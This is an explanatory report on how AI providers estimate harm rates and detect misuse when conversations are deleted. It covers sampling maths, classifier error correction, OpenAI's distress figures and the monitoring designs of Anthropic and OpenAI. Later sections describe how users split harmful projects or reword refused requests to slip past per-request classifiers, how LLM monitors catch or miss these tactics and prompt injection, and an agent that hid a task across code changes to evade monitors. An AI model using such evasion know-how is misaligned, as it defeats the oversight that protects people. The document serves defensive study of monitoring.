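A random sample also leaves out whatever the provider removed beforehand. *OpenAI Signals v3.0*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), draws on a million messages a month from people on consumer plans who say they are adults. Earlier editions also excluded deleted conversations and users who had opted out of model training. These exclusions are reasonable in a study of everyday use but would be a serious problem in a study of self-harm. The sample would miss a 16-year-old who gave their true age, and the earlier editions would also have missed a conversation about suicide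 that an adult deleted so that their family would not find it.

Reviewers who read a random sample spend nearly all their time on harmless conversations. Stratified sampling cuts down this work. The provider sorts conversations into groups by classifier score, draws a larger share of the high-scoring ones, and then weights each group's result by the group's share of all traffic:

harm rate = sum over groups of (share of traffic × harm rate within the group)

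In the earlier example of a chatbot with 10,000 conversations a week, the classifier flagged 239, of which 40 were harmful, and missed another 10 harmful ones among the 9,761 it left unflagged. The weighted sum is 0.0239 × 0.167 + 0.9761 × 0.00102, which gives the correct rate of 0.5%.

Unflagged conversations contribute more uncertainty to the estimated harm rate than flagged ones. One harmful conversation among 500 sampled unflagged ones would represent about 20 in the full traffic and raise the estimated rate by 0.2 percentage points. In a large service with these proportions, the most efficient plan would put about 78% of the reviews on unflagged conversations and need roughly a third as many reviews as a uniform sample for the same precision. Reviewing only flagged conversations gives the share of flags that are correct, but not a harm rate. Akpinar and colleagues note this limitation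 in their own checks on outside data, where they labelled only what their detectors had flagged.

A service that normally deletes conversations could ask some users for permission to keep and read theirs. This panel would leave out everyone who declines, and people may decline because they talk to the chatbot about an illness or a crime. Those who agree may write more carefully because they know someone could read their messages. If the provider invites people at random, it can compare those who accept with those who refuse on age, country and amount of use, and weight the panel to match everyone it invited. Weighting can't correct for differences the provider never recorded, such as whether a user has depression.

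OpenAI tested whether old public conversations could be used in place of current private ones. It took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat and had five recent models each write a new final reply. A judge model checked these replies for 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour, and OpenAI compared the results with estimates from live traffic, based on at least about 200,000 conversations per model. A provider that deletes all its traffic could not check public conversations this way, because it would have nothing to compare them with.

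A short-lived buffer would cover people who would never join a panel. The provider would hold a random share of conversations for perhaps an hour while a slow, careful judge model read each one in full, then delete the text and keep only the verdicts. Because no person would read the conversations, the judge's mistakes would go uncorrected into the estimated harm rate. The buffer would also miss anything that happened after the text was deleted, such as a user returning to the conversation that night. A customer with a zero data retention (ZDR) contract might object, since the provider would keep the text after the request was complete.

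### How many conversations a provider needs

Suppose reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and find nothing harmful. If the true harm rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the reviewers can state with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%. Dividing three by the sample size gives approximately the same limit. For a service with 100 million conversations a week, a rate of 0.1% would mean 100,000 harmful conversations a week, and the sample cannot rule that out.

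Measuring a rate takes far more reading than setting an upper limit. The usual formula for the sample size n is

n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (p × e²)

where e is the acceptable error as a fraction of the rate and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. To measure a rate of 0.15% to within a fifth of its value, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.9985 / (0.0015 × 0.04), or about 64,000 conversations. At one minute each, reading them would take one person around 27 working weeks. The sample would contain about 96 harmful conversations, and the precision depends almost entirely on that number. A harm ten times as rare would need ten times as many conversations to supply the same 96 cases.

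Detecting a change in a harm rate is harder still. A provider would need about 235,000 conversations from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.15% to 0.12%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If the provider adds random noise to published counts to protect privacy, detecting the change from those counts takes even more conversations.

A sample that gives a precise national rate can be nearly useless for estimating rates in smaller groups. In a sample of 100,000 messages, the monthly size Signals used before its latest edition, a condition present in 0.15% of messages would appear about 150 times. In a state that accounts for 1% of the messages, it would appear once or twice. OpenAI's *Data Dictionary* warns that results for smaller groups vary more for this reason. A small provider can have too few cases even without sampling.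 If a clinic's assistant holds 2,000 conversations a month and 0.15% are harmful, there would be only about three harmful conversations a month for staff to find, even if they read all of them.

These formulas also assume that conversations are independent of each other. In a large consumer service, a random sample will rarely include the same person twice. But a sample of 5,000 conversations from a companion app might come from only 200 people, and two of them could account for most of the harmful conversations. The margin of error then depends mainly on the number of people in the sample.

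### Traffic that leaves no text

A harm rate measured on retained conversations may not hold for deleted ones. People may choose a temporary chat because they are about to discuss something shameful or dangerous, in which case the retained chats would understate the harm rate. But some people use temporary chats for everything out of habit, including routine questions about tax forms. Businesses have their own reasons for choosing zero data retention (ZDR). A bank's help desk probably gets few conversations about suicide, while a companion app on the same terms might get many.

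The overall rate depends on the share of traffic that is unseen, u, the rate in the seen part, r, and the unknown rate in the unseen part, x:

overall rate = (1 − u) × r + u × x

Suppose 30% of all conversations leave no text, and reviewers find harm in 0.5% of the rest. The harm rate among the unseen conversations could in principle be anywhere from 0 to 100%, so the overall rate lies between 0.35% and 30.35%. If only 2% of conversations were unseen, the range would still be 0.49% to 2.49%.

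An assumption is needed to rule out even the implausible case that every deleted conversation was harmful. The highest value in the first range is 87 times the lowest. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) recommend that analysts give no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. If the provider assumes that the harm rate in unseen conversations is between a third and three times the rate in seen ones, the range narrows to 0.4% to 0.8%. The factor of three is a judgement, and stating it lets critics repeat the calculation with a different factor, such as ten.

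Safety signals give the provider some evidence for choosing the factor. If the same classifier flags ZDR traffic and retained traffic at similar rates, a twentyfold difference in harm becomes less likely. It is still possible, because the classifier may miss more harm in one kind of traffic, such as role-play on a companion app. The provider also needs to know what share of traffic is unseen. It can get this from billing records for API traffic, but not for models that run on users' own devices.

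### Correcting for the classifier's errors

A provider that can't have people read a sample may know only the share of conversations its classifier flagged. It can estimate the true rate from that share if it knows the classifier's sensitivity and specificity. The derivation starts from the flag-rate formula:

flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Multiplying out the last term and collecting everything that contains the true rate gives

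flagged share = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

Subtracting (1 − specificity) from both sides and dividing by the bracket leaves

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for language models that grade text.

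Now suppose a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.80 flags 0.5% of conversations.

| Specificity | Harmless conversations wrongly flagged | Corrected harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | none | 0.63% |
| 0.997 | 3 in 1,000 | 0.25% |
| 0.996 | 4 in 1,000 | 0.13% |
| 0.995 | 5 in 1,000 | 0 |
| 0.994 | 6 in 1,000 | −0.13% |

One extra false alarm per thousand harmless conversations lowers the estimate from 0.25% to 0.13%, and a second lowers it to zero. An error in the sensitivity changes the estimate much less. With specificity fixed at 0.997, the estimate is 0.29% if sensitivity is 0.70 and 0.22% if it is 0.90.

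The negative rate in the last row is impossible, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out for medical tests. It appears when the classifier flags fewer conversations than the number of false alarms expected from its specificity, so either the specificity figure is wrong or the shortfall is partly due to chance. Analysts often replace a negative rate with zero, which means only that false alarms could account for all the flags. Some of the flagged conversations may still be harmful.

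The formula cannot correct the flag rate if the classifier flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports such a case, in which an automated judge checked AI agents handling transactions for customers. The judge detected only about a fifth of the known failure patterns, and in one batch it raised no flags. The paper concludes that a flag rate near zero is little evidence of the true rate, and that any higher rate from such an insensitive judge is an undercount. The undercount is certain only if false alarms are rare. In the example of 10,000 conversations, the classifier missed some of the harm, but its false alarms still made the rate too high.

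Sensitivity and specificity are estimated from a limited number of labelled examples, and the margin of error for the harm rate has to include that uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows one way to do this, in a study of scientific peer review. The researchers had GPT-5.4 judge whether pairs of review comments were similar, and measured its accuracy on 164 labelled pairs. They then recalculated the corrected rate 10,000 times, each time redrawing the papers at random and varying the sensitivity and specificity within their likely range. The spread of the results gave the margin of error. They redrew whole papers because comments on the same paper resemble each other, and a chatbot company could redraw whole users for the same reason. GPT-5.4's specificity of 0.968 was good enough for that study, but for a harm present in 0.15% of conversations, it would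 produce about 21 false alarms for every harmful conversation, detected or not.

The correction also assumes that the classifier is equally accurate wherever the provider applies it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined the effect of measuring a judge's accuracy on one model's answers and reusing the figures for another model. Fiedler summarises a judge's quality as J, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions from a public benchmark, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Reusing one set of accuracy figures could give a confident result that favoured the wrong model.

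A provider faces the same risk when it replaces its chatbot's model and compares harm rates before and after. If the new model writes more warmly, the classifier may judge its replies less accurately, and part of that difference will appear in the corrected rates as a change in harm. A high J does not prevent the separate problem in the table above. The classifier there has a J of about 0.80, but the harm is so rare that even tiny errors in specificity are large relative to the harm rate.

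### Why specificity is the hardest figure to establish

A provider would need to label about 46,000 harmless conversations to distinguish a specificity of 0.997 from one of 0.996 with any confidence. If it labels 1,000 and the classifier wrongly flags three, the false-alarm rate could plausibly be anything from 0.06% to 0.87%, and the corrected harm rate in the example anything from zero to 0.55%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a method for dividing labelling between positive and negative examples that minimises the margin of error. With the numbers used here, the best split would be about 55 harmless conversations for each harmful one, nearly the reverse of how developers tend to build a safety test set.

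Developers can get a rough idea of a classifier's sensitivity by writing a few hundred ways in which a chatbot might encourage self-harm. Labelling more invented examples would not be enough to estimate its specificity, which depends on all the harmless things people discuss, including song lyrics, nursing exams, crime novels and jokes about dying of boredom, and on how often each comes up that week. A test set with too few crime novels will make the classifier look better than it is. If a television series about suicide becomes popular, false alarms may double for a month, and a provider that can't read any live text can't distinguish them from real cases.

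Most of this difficulty would go away if reviewers could read conversations, even if only the flagged ones. If 0.5% of conversations are flagged and reviewers find that 40% of the flags are correct, then 0.2% of all conversations are both flagged and harmful. Dividing by the sensitivity of 0.80 gives a harm rate of 0.25%, without using the specificity. Anthropic's ZDR terms would allow this review, while OpenAI would normally need its customers to check the flags. Neither company could measure the sensitivity on live ZDR traffic.

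### Combining a few human labels with many automated ones

Prediction-powered inference uses a classifier to sharpen a human estimate. People label a small random sample, and the classifier scores both that sample and all the remaining traffic. Researchers then calculate

estimate = harm rate in the human sample + λ × (flag rate in all traffic − flag rate in the human sample)

Suppose reviewers read 20,000 of a million conversations and find 50 harmful ones, or 0.25%. The classifier flags 0.55% of the conversations they read but only 0.50% of the full million. By chance, then, the sample contains a slightly higher share of flagged conversations, and probably of harmful ones too. The number λ (lambda) sets what fraction of that 0.05-point gap to subtract from the estimate. With λ at 0.4, the estimate falls from 0.25% to 0.23%.

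The version called PPI++ sets λ from the data to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the flags are unrelated to the human labels, λ comes out near zero and the estimate is close to what the random sample alone would give. A poor classifier thus wastes some computation but doesn't bias the result. In Fiedler's simulations, margins of error from PPI++ contained the true value about as often as they should even when the judge was weak, but those from the Rogan–Gladen correction did not when Fiedler reused accuracy figures across models. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) sets out a related estimator, which uses the labelled sample to estimate how often flagged and unflagged items are positive, applies those rates to the unlabelled items, and then adjusts for the average error in the labelled sample.

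Automated scores only modestly reduce the number of human labels needed when harm is rare. With a sensitivity of 0.80, a specificity of 0.997 and a true harm rate of 0.25%, the million automated scores would make 20,000 human labels about as informative as 29,000 human labels alone. This helps, but a provider would still need people to read thousands of conversations.

The conversations reviewed to estimate a harm rate have to be a random sample of the traffic that the rate describes, and a promise of deletion rules that out. A provider could sample from a panel of consenting users, but the result would apply to the kind of people who join panels. It could also have a judge model, instead of human reviewers, label conversations in a short-lived buffer, but it would then be estimating how often the judge flags conversations as harmful.

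### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

The best-known rates of this kind come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October.

| What OpenAI looked for | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
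| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like, had outside mental-health experts review its definitions, and used a detection system to find matching conversations in live traffic. OpenAI accepted some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. The post gives no sample size, sensitivity, specificity or margin of error, and does not make clear whether OpenAI corrected the rates for false positives.

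The corrected rate depends heavily on the system's sensitivity and specificity. If the system flagged 0.15% of users and its sensitivity was 0.80, the correction formula would give a true rate of about 0.13% at a specificity of 0.9995 and zero at 0.9985. If there were no false alarms but the system caught only half of the real cases, the true rate would be 0.30%. False alarms also accumulate over a week. A system that scored each message separately and wrongly flagged one in 20,000 would mistakenly flag about 0.15% of users who sent 30 messages a week.

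OpenAI calls the rates an initial analysis. It cautions that small differences in measurement can greatly affect the estimated rates of such rare events, that the estimates may change substantially, and that later figures may not be comparable. Some users showed signs in more than one category, so the three weekly rates can't be added together. The rates cover only ChatGPT, not companion apps that other companies build on OpenAI's models.

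Journalists have nevertheless turned the suicide figure into a number of people. In August 2026, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied the 0.15% to 900 million weekly users and got more than 1.35 million people a week. The user count was newer than the rate. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) had reported more than 900 million weekly users in February but gave no new rates of distress. The calculation therefore assumes that the rate stayed the same while ChatGPT gained users and OpenAI replaced its models.

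### Distressed users and undesired replies

All of these rates describe the state of users. NPR reported on Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided in ChatGPT for months and died by suicide in February 2025, and whose therapist had not known she was suicidal. A user who explicitly tells ChatGPT about a suicide plan counts towards the 0.15% whether the reply is careful or reckless, so the figure measures exposure rather than the quality of replies.

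OpenAI reports the model's behaviour separately, as the share of replies that don't fully comply with its guides. It estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut this share in live traffic by 65% for suicide and self-harm, by 65% for difficult mental-health conversations and by about 80% for emotional reliance, compared with the version released on 15 August 2025. It didn't give the starting share for any of the three categories. A 65% cut could take undesired replies from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. If 1.35 million people a week do mention suicidal plans, 13,500 of them receive an undesired reply at a rate of 1%, and 135,000 at a rate of 10%.

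Whether a reply is "undesired" is also a matter of judgement. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies from the new model and older ones. Compared with GPT-4o, they rated 52% fewer of the new model's replies as undesired in conversations about suicide and self-harm, 42% fewer in those involving emotional reliance and 39% fewer in other mental-health conversations. Any two experts agreed on whether a reply was acceptable in 71 to 77% of cases. If half the replies were undesired, two people guessing at random would agree half the time, so the experts' agreement was well above chance but far from consensus. OpenAI published no comparable figure for how often clinicians agree that a user's messages show suicidal intent, and the 0.15% depends on that judgement.

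Since then, OpenAI has published more about its models than about its users' distress. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reported in October 2026 that newer models followed OpenAI's safety policies in roughly 99% of replies during long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of failure, 63% of conversations with 100 replies would contain at least one failure, though in practice failures probably cluster. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* relayed figures from OpenAI's first report on teenage users, which were mostly about time and study habits and did not include a rate of conversations about suicide.

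Simulated conversations cannot show how often a failure happens in ordinary use, because developers choose them to be difficult. For its 2025 tests, OpenAI picked cases likely to produce bad replies and warned that the error rates did not represent average traffic. OpenAI adds that models increasingly recognise tests, which can distort their behaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues try to estimate real frequencies more closely. They take past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, delete the old model's last reply, and have a new model write a replacement. They use the share of bad replacements to estimate how often the new model will misbehave after release. The method needs stored conversations, so it can't cover deleted ones. It also tests only one reply at a time, so the estimate leaves out any effect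 the new model would have had by steering the conversation differently in earlier messages.

A live estimate of undesired replies to suicidal users also depends on which conversations OpenAI detects. Its detection system is most likely to catch people who state their intentions plainly, and a chatbot is also most likely to respond well to them. Both may miss the risk when someone only asks how high a particular bridge is. The failure rate among detected conversations would then be lower than the rate among all conversations with suicidal users.

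## Detecting misuse spread over many conversations

A provider that deletes every conversation can still check each one, but it can't compare them. This matters most for deliberate misuse, where the user wants to harm someone else and has a reason to avoid attention. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both concluded that checking requests one at a time was no longer enough for their most capable models. Both designed systems that temporarily keep the text in a form their own staff can't read.

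### Harm that no single request reveals

A person can divide a harmful project into parts that each look harmless. Axios reported an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy: someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and later asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A network administrator might ask any of these questions for routine work, and they suggest an attack only when read together.

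People can also reword a request after the chatbot refuses it. A classifier that judges each attempt separately could make a mistake on any of them. If it catches 95% of attempts and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A system with a record of earlier attempts would detect this more easily, because a long run of refusals is itself suspicious.

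When several accounts work together, even the full history of one account contains only part of the project. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations, drawn from Anthropic's September threat report. In it, an AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as e-mail) delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

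Someone who steals a company's API key can send requests under that company's name. Each request looks ordinary on its own (Help Net Security, *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, 2026), so the provider has to compare the requests with the company's usual traffic. For example, a law firm's account that starts producing network software would stand out only to someone who knew that it normally drafts contracts.

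A provider can detect some of this misuse without storing anything. A deployer's software usually resends the whole conversation at every turn, so a classifier that reads the whole of the latest request can check everything said so far. The provider can no longer see the pattern when the user starts a new conversation or switches to another account.

### How well monitors follow a long conversation

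*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests how well software detects harm that develops within one conversation. The Oxford researchers built a dataset of about 6,200 AI agent transcripts. In 582 of them, the user divides a harmful goal into between three and thirteen requests. Another 582 mix harmless requests into the same sequences, and 583 are harmless throughout. A further 2,828 involve prompt injection, in which the harmful instruction is hidden in something the agent reads, such as an e-mail. In the remaining 1,644, the agent starts on a harmful goal divided into requests and then refuses to continue.

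Each monitor was a language model separate from the agent. It read the transcript step by step and gave it a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The researchers set the flagging threshold so that each monitor flagged at most 10% of harmless transcripts, then counted how many harmful ones it caught.

They also measured timing, using a "harm window" that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent e-mail at message 25 and sends the stolen data at message 68. A monitor gets credit if its first flag falls between those points. A flag at message 1 would be too early to justify stopping the agent, and one at message 71 would be too late to protect the data.

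| What the monitor reads and judges | Divided requests: caught | Divided requests: first flag in the window | Prompt injection: caught | Prompt injection: first flag in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| The whole conversation, judging its overall intent | 96% | 17% | No usable threshold | No usable threshold |
| The whole conversation, judging the agent's current action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
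| Quotations picked from the conversation | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

With Google's Gemma 4 as the monitor, reading the whole conversation raised the share of divided projects caught from 78% to between 93% and 96%. The 78% is surprisingly high for a monitor with no memory. One likely reason is that an agent has to act on the harmful goal eventually, and the message in which it does so can be alarming even without context.

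The monitor that judged overall intent did best at catching divided projects but failed on prompt injection, where it flagged 63% of harmless transcripts even at its strictest usable setting. Those transcripts still contain the malicious instruction, but the agent ignores it, so a monitor that responds to alarming content has little to distinguish them from successful attacks.

Most of the badly timed flags on divided projects came too early. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags and found that many were on preparatory steps that did no direct harm, while one came before anything harmful had appeared. An early flag is a serious fault in a system that stops the agent automatically, but it matters less in one that alerts a security team afterwards, where the share of attacks caught is a more useful measure. The timing scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best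 threshold on the same transcripts they used for scoring. Choosing it on separate transcripts lowered Gemma's timing scores for divided projects by about 12 percentage points on average.

With most of the models tested, even the monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28 to 48% of transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. The researchers count these flags as false alarms because the agent did nothing wrong. A provider looking for repeated attempts at misuse might want these flags, but it could not then count each flag as a harmful reply.

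A 10% false-alarm rate would be unworkable on live traffic, because a service with 100,000 harmless conversations a day would produce 10,000 false flags. The transcripts are also artificial. One model wrote all the agent's messages and simulated its tools, and language models marked where the harm began in the divided projects. When two different models marked the same 40 transcripts, they chose exactly the same message in 67.5% of cases. Pramod and colleagues add that good results on the benchmark do not show how a monitor would perform against someone trying to defeat it.

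Each transcript contains a single conversation, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a monitor can connect separate conversations or accounts. A provider could run the best of these monitors under zero data retention (ZDR), because all the text they need is in the current request. The results therefore support reading whole conversations before deletion much more than they support keeping text for weeks.

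### From 30-day logs to storage the customer controls

Anthropic first chose to keep the text of conversations. On 9 June 2026 it designated Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as "covered models", which it considers substantially more capable than earlier models and riskier if misused. It retains prompts and replies from covered models for at least 30 days, even when customers use the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. It then deletes them automatically, unless it is investigating a safety problem or the law requires it to keep them. Anthropic has since also designated versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both models. Fable is generally available, but only approved partners can use Mythos.

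Anthropic justifies retention by arguing that sophisticated misuse can span many sessions and accounts, so software needs to compare activity over "a meaningful period of time". Help Net Security notes that the company has not explained why that period should be 30 days.

Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, it acknowledged real risks to its business, especially if competitors did not follow. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers complained on social media. Companies in regulated industries would also have to notify their own customers, amend contracts and satisfy internal rules on storing sensitive material before Anthropic could hold their data.

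On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across related interactions while keeping OpenAI's promise of zero data retention (ZDR). Microsoft and Databricks were among the early testers, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web. OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. It is unclear whether the paper has appeared, and the preview describes the system only in outline.

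Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* also offered eligible customers ZDR on the Fable models for internal business applications until EFS was ready. Anthropic can withdraw the offer in response to misuse. Its real-time classifiers still checked this traffic, but the company no longer had the stored text it had called essential a few weeks earlier. Anthropic says the offer was meant to make the transition smooth. It evidently thought temporarily weaker monitoring was acceptable for customers it had selected.

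EFS opened as a public beta on 23 November. On 24 November, Anthropic's page on covered models still described a phased rollout beginning that autumn. The beta may be the first phase, since it does not yet work on Microsoft's Foundry platform.

### What happens to the text

Both designs retain the conversations they monitor. "Zero data retention" here means that the provider keeps no copy it can read. The customer either keeps the copy or holds the keys to it.

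With EFS, the customer supplies storage in its own Amazon or Google cloud account. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports, based on Anthropic's documentation, that the stored records can include prompts, replies and the model's reasoning. Anthropic and its cloud partners delete their temporary copies after the transfer. Metz reports that customers using Mythos and Fable must still keep the records for 30 days. When Anthropic announced the system in September, The Stack wrote that customers store the records under their own retention policies. The two accounts are consistent if 30 days is a minimum, but neither makes that clear.

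OpenAI's version for ZDR customers likewise leaves the content on infrastructure the customers control. OpenAI is also developing an option to store the content itself, encrypted with keys only the customer holds. That may suit a small company that doesn't want to run its own archive.

Under both designs, automated systems read the conversations. Customers who use EFS hold the encryption keys and set the access rules, but the monitoring software must still be able to read the records. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company runs this software, and the data stay within its environment. Metz describes "occasional 15-minute scans". Anthropic says its software analyses a rolling window of traffic but has not disclosed the window's length, so outsiders can't tell how slowly an operation would have to unfold for the software to miss it.

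The protection against human readers depends partly on who controls the software, because a provider that can change the program that reads the text could in principle change what the program sends back. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that technologies such as confidential computing can provide stronger, more auditable guarantees than a policy alone. Tetali also lists software updates, incidents and appeals among the difficulties of such systems. OpenAI is separately testing private inference, which would hide prompts and replies from the company even while the model processes them.

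When EFS detects a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case". Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that each case includes the harm category, the status of the case and identification numbers for the flagged transcripts. The case contains no prompts or replies. The customer can feed these cases into the software its security team already uses for other alerts. Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot open the transcripts. In OpenAI's design, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity.

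The customer's staff then investigate. Abdullahi says they review the flagged transcripts and report back to Anthropic, but Exame says that staff cannot directly read the records EFS stores. A customer might still find the transcripts by looking up their numbers in its own logs, if it keeps any and the numbers match. Otherwise its security team would have little more information than Anthropic does.

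OpenAI can use its signal to decide whether to take action against a customer. A customer who disagrees can investigate in its own systems and send OpenAI relevant material in an appeal. Anthropic's September announcement describes no appeal procedure.

### When the customer investigates itself

The customer who reviews a flag may be the one misusing the model. A bank would want to stop an employee who is planning an attack or a thief who has stolen its key. But the owner of a small firm set up to commit fraud has a strong incentive to report the flag as a false alarm, and also learns from the alert that the system has detected something.

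The provider could learn little from flagged customers' explanations, as an invented example shows. Of 10,000 customers, five are misusing the model. The monitor flags four of them and 20 innocent customers, a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%. All 24 say they were doing authorised security testing. If the provider had kept the text, a reviewer could probably distinguish many of the real cases from the false ones. Without it, the provider can either suspend all 24, punishing the 20 innocent customers, or accept every explanation and let the four continue.

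The provider could ask for evidence, and innocent customers would often have good reason to supply it. But a law firm may be unable to share privileged documents, and a guilty customer could send only the harmless parts. If the provider treated refusal as a sign of guilt, it would pressure customers to give up the confidentiality the system promised them.

Anthropic says many customers can't let outsiders do this review because strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material, non-public financial information or drug-safety reports. It says the customers' own staff already have the necessary training and clearance. This argument is persuasive for a large bank with a security department. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers on the design, but Help Net Security describes them as a self-selected group of large buyers. Customers must also answer the alerts themselves, however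 small their staff.

Both providers can still act without the customer's agreement. OpenAI can take enforcement action based on an alert, and Anthropic continues to apply its usage policy and enforcement systems. The systems are also open only to eligible customers, so the companies can screen out suspicious ones in advance. These powers reduce the risk from dishonest customers, but the companies could still suspend an honest one.

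Misuse is also harder to detect when it is spread over accounts that belong to different customers. Software could compare all the accounts within one customer, such as a bank, but two customers' records would be in separate stores under separate keys. OpenAI cited the threat of coordination across accounts as one reason for its system, and Anthropic cited it as a reason for retention. Neither company explains in its announcement whether the software can compare text from two customers or whether the provider can only compare the alerts.

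Exame reports that EFS on Anthropic's own platform covers requests sent through its Messages API, the standard way to exchange messages with Claude. It does not automatically cover uploaded files, the results of batch jobs or sessions with the company's managed agents.

Neither system covers consumer chat. Providers normally store those conversations, so they can search them for patterns by other means, within their retention limits. Anthropic names offensive cyber and biological capabilities and stolen credentials as concerns, and OpenAI's examples involve attackers and agents that exceed their authority. Neither announcement mentions looking for signs that a companion app's user is becoming more isolated over months of affectionate replies, which no single conversation would reveal either.

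### Detection rates

Neither OpenAI's preview nor Anthropic's September announcement gives a detection rate or a false-positive rate. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details about how it would handle false positives. The Oxford benchmark did not test either product, so its results can't supply the missing rates.

The companies could partly measure how well their detection works without reading customers' conversations. Testers could run staged attacks through a consenting customer's account and count how many produced an alert. This would estimate sensitivity to the kinds of attack the testers had thought of. Estimating false alarms would be harder, because it depends on honest reports from customers. Until these estimates exist, a provider can't convert a number of alerts into a rate of misuse.

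### Keeping only a running risk score

A provider could instead discard the text and keep a single number for each account. After every request, it would update the number:

new total = d × old total + score of the latest request

Here d is a number slightly below 1 that makes older suspicions count for less over time, and the score comes from the classifier that already checks the request. Both companies already keep some classifier output under ZDR.

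This method suits repeated attempts at a refused request. If a user makes 20 attempts that each score 0.4, the total reaches about 8, ignoring the fading, compared with 0.2 for 20 routine requests that each score 0.01. A harmful project split across conversations is much harder to detect. If it has 20 parts and the classifier scores each at 0.02 because it looks harmless, the total is only 0.4, and the system can't connect the parts because it has discarded their subject matter.

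Large accounts can reach high totals without doing anything wrong. A company that sends 5,000 routine requests a day, with an average score of 0.010, would reach a total of 50. Dividing by the number of requests corrects for size, but it also hides a thief who uses the company's stolen key. If the thief adds the 20 suspicious attempts to the company's normal traffic, the average rises only to about 0.012. Separate totals for each end user would help, provided the deployer passes on a consistent identifier for each person.

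Some experimental evidence supports keeping a record of suspicion. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over several proposed changes to a program. Monitors that were only given more of the history failed to catch it, and the only one that succeeded tracked how suspicion built up. But the study tested a misbehaving coding agent, so it does not establish that a single number would be enough to track a human user across unrelated conversations.

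A running score reveals much less about a customer than a month of stored conversations, but a mistakenly high score on someone's account could still harm them and would be difficult to contest. For example, a nurse who had asked many questions about overdoses for an exam could not point to the text behind the score unless the deployer had kept a copy.

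## Counting harms with secure hardware and statistical noise

To learn how common a harm is, a provider needs only a total, not the names of the people involved. Software could read every conversation, count the harms and release only the total. Anthropic built a similar system for stored conversations in 2024. Google's researchers have since added a mathematical limit on what published results can reveal about any one conversation, and have moved some of the counting into hardware designed to block access by Google's own staff.

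### Clio and its need for stored text

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system of the same name, which summarises how people use Claude without staff having to read the chats. A language model extracts attributes from each conversation, such as its topic and language. Software turns the topic into an embedding and groups similar conversations with k-means, which places a chosen number of centres among the embeddings and assigns each embedding to the nearest one. A model then writes a title and summary for each group from a few of its conversations. Because there can be thousands of groups, the system arranges them in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start at "Writing assistance" and work down to help with a dark comedy.

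Anthropic instructs the models to leave out private details when they summarise a conversation and when they describe a group. Clio also discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of too few. Finally, a model checks each description and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

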